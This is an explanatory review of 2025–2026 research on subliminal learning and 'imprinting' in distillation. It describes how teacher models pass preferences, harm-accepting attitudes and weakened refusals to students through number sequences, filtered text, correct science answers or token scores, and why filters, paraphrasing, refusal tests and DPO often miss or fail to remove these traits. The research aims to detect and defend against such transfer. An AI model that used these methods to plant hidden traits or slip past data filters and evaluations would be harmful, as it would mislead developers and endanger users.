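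The trait is hard to detect in the data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) recounts that Cloud and colleagues asked other models to judge the number sequences and also gave models the sequences as examples in a prompt, but neither method revealed the trait. Shuffling the numbers across replies sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, which suggests that the order of the numbers mattered more than how often the teacher used each one.

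This isn't true of every model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced a teacher's number sequences with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. The random sequences preserved 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in small Pythia models and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. An independent replication, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), confirmed the basic effect but found that its strength depended on the trait, the task and the model, and that some models didn't show it.

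### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for why this happens when teacher and student start from the same parameters. Suppose that learning the trait changed the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. The student trains to match the teacher's outputs on unrelated prompts. Let J describe how those outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. With a squared-error loss and a step size of η, the argument is:

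difference in outputs = JΔ
student's first step = η Jᵀ J Δ
overlap with the teacher's change = Δ · (η Jᵀ J Δ) = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's first step never points away from the change that gave the teacher its trait. If the trait affects the outputs at all, the step points at least partly towards that change.

In a toy example, a model has two parameters, a and b, that both start at 0. Its number output is a + b, and its fondness for owls is a + 2b. Owl training moves the teacher to a = 1 and b = 2, which gives a number output of 3 and a fondness of 5. The student trains only to bring its number output closer to 3. One training step with a step size of 0.1 raises both of its parameters to 0.3 and its fondness for owls to 0.9.

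Suppose a different student's number output is a − b. The same training moves it to a = 0.3 and b = −0.3, so its fondness for owls falls to −0.3. If the student and teacher don't start from the same model, training on the teacher's numbers could move the trait in either direction.

The guarantee covers only a small first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that later steps may stop following the teacher's change, especially if the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on a small image classifier, using Cloud and colleagues' set-up. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher trained to recognise digits, and the student trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs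 on images of random noise.

The student still recognised 55 percent of real digits on average, compared with about 10 percent for guessing. Its updates pointed slightly towards better digit recognition on 78 percent of steps. When the researchers removed that part of each update, accuracy fell to 10 percent, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. This very weak push towards digit recognition, repeated over many steps, was enough to transfer the skill.

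Experiments with language models mostly support the importance of a shared base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen students on numbers from OLMo teachers, and vice versa. When the teachers preferred cats, dogs or tigers, no student's preference for the teacher's animal rose by more than 1.3 percentage points, and several fell. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same limit for a skill. It trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student of the same base model on the teacher's answers to ordinary instructions. In the strongest version, the student's accuracy rose from about 27 to 60 percent. A Nemotron student, which had a different base model, stayed at just under 10 percent.

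Hadley and Gultepe suggest that the numbers reflect accidental connections in a model's parameters, which only a closely related model shares. To test this, they added random noise to a model's parameters and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the signal depended on meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives, the noise should have weakened it. Instead, the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model.

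Transfer doesn't require a shared base model. Tang and colleagues found statistically significant transfer between small models that differed in their initial parameters, pretraining data, size or architecture. When Pythia teachers and students shared a base model, 97 percent of students ended with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase was 35.3 percentage points. When initial parameters and data order both differed, 19 percent did, and the median increase was 0.8 points. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it harmed the students' general language ability.

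Traits may pass between model families more easily through ordinary text than through numbers. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers everyday instructions, and a filter removes answers that mention the teacher's favourite country, religion or politician. Feng and colleagues report that later work attributed transfer between different models to faint traces of the preference in the wording, which a careful reader can often detect. A student from any family could learn from these traces because they depend on meaning rather than shared parameters.

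### Why training settings change the result

Researchers have disagreed about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that it depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. They found the strongest transfer with a moderate number of added parameters and none when they trained the whole model.

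Feng and colleagues showed that this pattern came from using one learning rate throughout. With the learning rate tuned for each setting, the smallest adapters transferred the trait best. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired a strong preference for cats. A developer therefore can't conclude from a small trial without side effects that a dataset is safe.

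Whether a trait shows up can also depend on the system prompt used in the test. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers when tested with that same prompt, but in only 0.9 percent with Qwen's usual one. A test that uses a different system prompt from training could easily miss an acquired trait.

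### Imprinting through correct answers

Number sequences are unusual training data. In *Imprinting* (October 2026), Tang and Yen tested a setup closer to normal distillation, in which teachers with different attitudes to human harm correctly answered the same science and maths questions. They call the resulting change in a student's behaviour imprinting.

They measured these attitudes with ManagerBench, which puts a model in charge of an operation and has it choose between advancing its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. In one scenario, a delivery company's AI can halve delivery times by using routes with a 5 percent chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Harm avoidance is the share of such scenarios in which the model chooses the safer option. The benchmark also has control scenarios where only property is at risk, to measure whether the model will accept a reasonable risk of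 damage to reach its goal.

Tang and Yen trained two versions of Qwen3-32B as teachers, using 22 short scenarios with two possible endings each. The harm-accepting teacher learned endings such as treating a 2 percent chance of injury as low enough to proceed, and the harm-avoiding teacher learned the opposite endings. During training, they pushed each teacher's internal activity towards the ending it was not meant to learn, to make the trained behaviour more robust. Harm avoidance was 50.6 percent in the original model, 24.9 percent in the harm-accepting teacher and 56.3 percent in the harm-avoiding one. Neither teacher changed significantly in general ability or in how often it complied with harmful requests.

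The three teachers, the original model and its two altered versions, then answered the same questions. The researchers kept only the questions that each teacher and a control model trained on neutral scenarios had answered correctly at least once. This left about 6,900 questions, with one correct answer from each teacher. The students were Qwen2.5 7B, an older model in the Qwen teacher's series, and two models from other families, Ministral 8B and Granite 4.1 8B. The researchers repeated the experiment with teachers made from Mistral Small 3.2 24B.

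The table shows the students' harm avoidance in percent.

| Teacher family | Student | Untrained | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 7B | 35.3 | 45.6 | 31.0 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3 | Ministral 8B | 14.0 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3 | Granite 4.1 8B | 24.1 | 44.7 | 28.1 | 51.5 |
| Mistral | Qwen2.5 7B | 35.3 | 26.6 | 30.8 | 44.3 |
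| Mistral | Ministral 8B | 14.0 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 16.4 |
| Mistral | Granite 4.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.0 | 30.3 | 30.7 |

With Qwen3 teachers, students of the harm-avoiding teacher were 15 to 28 points more harm-avoidant than students of the harm-accepting teacher. The difference persisted when Tang and Yen retrained the Qwen2.5 and Granite students with two other random seeds, ranging from 16.7 to 27.7 points. With Mistral teachers, the effect was weaker, and it was almost absent in Granite students. The cause of this difference is unknown.

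After distillation from the harm-accepting teacher, the Granite and Ministral students avoided harm slightly more often than before. The Qwen2.5 student avoided it less often, but the decrease wasn't statistically significant. Distillation from the original Qwen3 raised harm avoidance in all three students, and most of that gain was missing with the harm-accepting version. A developer who compared a student only with the same model before distillation would probably have missed the teacher's influence.

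The harm-avoiding teacher's students also became less willing to accept damage to property. In the control scenarios, Qwen2.5's rate of pragmatic choices fell from 93.5 percent before training to 85.4 percent afterwards. It had become more cautious in general as well as more concerned about people.

The teacher's attitude had no consistent effect on refusals in HarmBench. Qwen2.5's attack success rate rose from 12.5 percent to between 20.5 and 22 percent after it learned from any of the three Qwen3 teachers, much like the loss of refusals that other researchers have found after training on harmless data. The student of the harm-avoiding teacher had the highest rate of the three. A refusal test would therefore not have revealed the change in how these students weighed business goals against people's safety.

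### What carries the influence

Tang and Yen investigated whether the effect comes from divergence tokens. These are tokens in an answer that the teacher that wrote it would choose, but that the other teacher, given the same preceding text, would not. About 2 percent of the tokens in the answers were divergence tokens.

Schrodi and colleagues introduced the idea to study number sequences. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that they found a student still acquired the trait when trained on those positions alone, and that excluding them weakened the effect. The paper also measured how much more probable each token became when a model had a biased prompt instead of a neutral one. On average, five tokens accounted for about 70 percent of the total difference in an answer.

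To test divergence tokens in ordinary answers, Tang and Yen left those tokens out of the training loss. The difference between the two teachers' students fell by 29 percent for Qwen2.5, from 27.7 to 19.6 points, and by 59 percent for Granite, from 23.5 to 9.5 points. Excluding the same number of other, randomly chosen positions didn't reduce the difference. The students' accuracy on new science questions didn't change significantly in either case.

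Divergence tokens are therefore an important part of the signal but not all of it. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. With 60,000 training examples, masking only the first divergence token in each one reduced the paper's measure of transfer from 8.5 to 7.1.

Most divergence tokens were common words, punctuation or formatting. But the harm-accepting teacher diverged unusually often on "spread", "round" and "highlights", and the harm-avoiding teacher on "hold", "outcome" and "alone". These words, or close variants of them, appear in the endings that Tang and Yen had used to train the corresponding teachers. For example, one harm-accepting ending treats "spread harm" as lighter, and one harm-avoiding ending is to "hold the change". The teachers may have carried some of this vocabulary, and perhaps the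 way of thinking that went with it, into their science answers. This would help explain why the influence reached other model families, when traits passed through number sequences mostly don't. Tang and Yen didn't test this explanation.

Paraphrasing the answers didn't remove the influence. Each of the three untrained student models rewrote the teachers' answers, and the researchers trained all three students on each rewritten set. In all nine combinations, the student trained on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers still avoided harm significantly more often than the one trained on the harm-accepting teacher's answers. After Qwen2.5 rewrote the answers, 63 to 66 percent of the words from divergence positions were still divergence tokens. The rewriting model also influenced the students, since all three Qwen2.5 students avoided harm less than the untrained model when Ministral had rewritten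 their training data.

A student can pick up a teacher's trait without seeing any text the teacher wrote. In an on-policy version of the experiment, Qwen2.5 and Granite students wrote their own answers, and the Qwen3 teachers only scored the tokens. For Qwen2.5, harm avoidance was 28.4 percent with scores from the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8 percent with scores from the harm-avoiding teacher. For Granite, it was 33.4 and 42.5 percent. These differences are much smaller than those from teacher-written answers, but both are statistically significant. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) reports a related result in which a judge model's hidden trait reached a student through even less information, a single score for each of the student's answers.

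Tang and colleagues' on-policy experiments suggest one way a student can pick up a trait from unrelated data. Their teacher model had a strong preference for bears, and they removed text about bears from the training data. Filtering the text couldn't remove the preference from the teacher's probabilities. The teacher still gave "bear" and related words a higher probability at many positions, and the student learned to match those probabilities. When the researchers left animal names out of the loss, transfer fell sharply, though some remained when the teacher and student were copies of the same model.

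### Training the influence away

Tang and Yen also tried to correct the students after distillation. They used DPO to train students of both the original Qwen3 and its harm-accepting version on 5,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers.

| Student | Teacher | Harm avoidance before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 45.6% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0% | 39.3% |
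| Granite 4.1 8B | Original | 44.7% | 72.5% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | Harm-accepting | 28.1% | 65.5% |

DPO made every student more harm-avoidant, but the harm-accepting teacher's students were still less so than the original teacher's. The gap barely changed for Qwen2.5, from 14.6 to 12.8 points, and fell from 16.6 to 7.0 points for Granite. DPO on pairs that resembled ManagerBench scenarios didn't remove it either. After DPO on general safety preferences, the harm-accepting teacher's Granite student was safer by this measure than the original teacher's had been before DPO, so the remaining gap doesn't necessarily make a model unsafe in absolute terms.

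Supervised fine-tuning on answers from the same safety dataset reduced harm avoidance to below 8 percent for all four students, and they complied with about 60 percent of HarmBench requests. The reason is unclear, but the result shows that training on a safety dataset will not necessarily repair a student.

Changing the mix of training answers was more promising. Replacing half of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with answers from the original Qwen3 raised Qwen2.5's harm avoidance from 31.0 to 47.4 percent, about the same as with the original teacher alone. Granite needed three-quarters of the answers to come from the original. A developer can mix in another teacher's answers without knowing what is wrong with the first teacher, but this helps only if the second teacher doesn't have the same fault.

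### How transfer grows with the teacher's faults

A developer would also want to know whether a slightly compromised teacher is a serious risk. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) changed each teacher's internal activity along its refusal direction to weaken its refusals by controlled amounts. The altered teacher then answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and they used the answers to train a student that began as the same model.

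They define the transfer ratio as the share of the teacher's loss of safety that appears in the student:

τ = (student's ASR − control student's ASR) / (altered teacher's ASR − original teacher's ASR)

The control student learned from the unaltered teacher, so subtracting its attack success rate (ASR) from the other student's removes the effect of harmless training. At the strongest setting, the altered Qwen2.5 teacher complied with 92 percent of harmful requests, up from 4 percent originally. Its student complied with 60 percent and the control student with 6 percent. Dividing the 54-point difference between the students by the teacher's 88-point increase gives τ = 0.61.

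| Strength of the change | Llama 2 teacher's ASR | Llama 2 student's ASR | Qwen2.5 teacher's ASR | Qwen2.5 student's ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

The Llama student stayed nearly as safe as the control until its teacher was complying with almost every request, while the Qwen student became steadily less safe as its teacher did. A safe student is therefore weak evidence of a safe teacher, at least for Llama 2. König and colleagues think Llama's stronger original alignment may have made it less susceptible to mild influence.

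The experiment used only 100 harmful requests and one training run for each setting, so the exact ratios are uncertain. At the strongest setting, 19 percent of the Llama teacher's outputs in the safety test were incoherent. The researchers filtered the training answers only for repetition and failed generation. A teacher with weakened refusals may write fewer warnings in answers to harmless questions, and the student could have learned from that visible difference. The results measure how much unsafe behaviour passes from teacher to student through answers to harmless prompts, but they don't show that the signal was hidden.

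Ordinary mistakes may also pass to students more readily than correct answers do. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, first released in October 2025, trained over 4,000 models to study what distillation transfers. They compared each distilled student with two controls. One was a model trained independently of the teacher, and the other learned from a fake teacher that gave every class the same probability. They then measured how much distillation increased agreement with the real teacher:

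increase = student's agreement with the teacher − control's agreement with the teacher

They calculated this separately for inputs the teacher got right and wrong. When distillation clearly made a student more like its teacher, the similarity often increased more on inputs the teacher got wrong. This imbalance grew as training relied more on the teacher. The fake teacher often improved accuracy more than the real one, so some of distillation's usual benefit may have little to do with the teacher's knowledge.

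Part of the imbalance may be unavoidable. Suppose a control model agrees with the teacher on 95 percent of the inputs the teacher gets right, because it gets most of them right too, but on only 40 percent of those the teacher gets wrong. Agreement on the correct answers can then rise by at most 5 points, while agreement on the errors can rise by up to 60. Agreement could therefore rise more on the errors even if the student has no special tendency to learn mistakes, though the copied errors can still do harm. The experiments mainly used image and audio classifiers, along with very small language models trained on Shakespeare, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to chat models.

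### A censored teacher whose student wasn't censored

In July 2026, the AI company CTGT published a result that seems to contradict imprinting. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning written by the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash. They tested whether the student would also learn the teacher's censorship of topics sensitive to the Chinese government.

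The test used 152 pairs of questions that were alike except for the country involved. For example, one question is about the famine during China's Great Leap Forward, and its partner is about the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four judge models from different American companies scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. The difference in scores within each pair shows whether a model avoids Chinese topics in particular or difficult topics in general.

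On the 76 question pairs about core political topics, the teacher's answers to the China-related questions scored 45.45 points higher for censorship than its answers to the other questions in the pairs. The difference was 0.43 points for the original GPT-OSS-120B, 0.26 for a version trained on its own corrected answers, and −1.39 for the student. The student improved at financial reasoning, so the training had worked, but it showed no sign of having learned the censorship. CTGT has a commercial interest in this result because it builds models this way, though it released its questions, code and data.

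The two studies could both be right, because the teachers' traits were very different. Tang and Yen trained their teachers in a general attitude to risk and responsibility, which could affect the wording of many answers. DeepSeek's censorship depends on the subject. When DeepSeek answers a question about bond yields, it may choose the same words as an uncensored version would, leaving nothing about censorship for a student to learn. The owl teacher differed from both because its system prompt was active while it wrote every number.

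Tang and Yen compared students of two opposite versions of one teacher, whereas CTGT had no uncensored version of DeepSeek and so compared its student with the untouched and self-trained versions of the same model. CTGT's comparison would have shown little wrong with the harm-accepting teacher's students. This objection has limits, because CTGT's paired questions measured censorship of Chinese topics directly, and even a tenth of the teacher's 45-point difference would have been noticeable beside a student score near zero.

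The choice of models may matter too. CTGT's student had 120 billion parameters, compared with 7 or 8 billion in *Imprinting*, and its teacher came from an unrelated family. Tang and Yen found almost no imprinting from Mistral teachers to Granite, so a single pair of models can't establish that a trait never transfers. Their students also didn't consistently pick up the teacher's attitude on HarmBench. Censorship may resemble refusal, which depends on recognising certain requests, more than it resembles a general way of weighing risks.

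A direct test would compare two versions of DeepSeek that differ only in their censorship. If their answers to the same finance questions contained almost no divergence tokens, CTGT's result would be expected. If the answers did diverge but the students trained on them did not, the explanation would have to be the student or the kind of trait.
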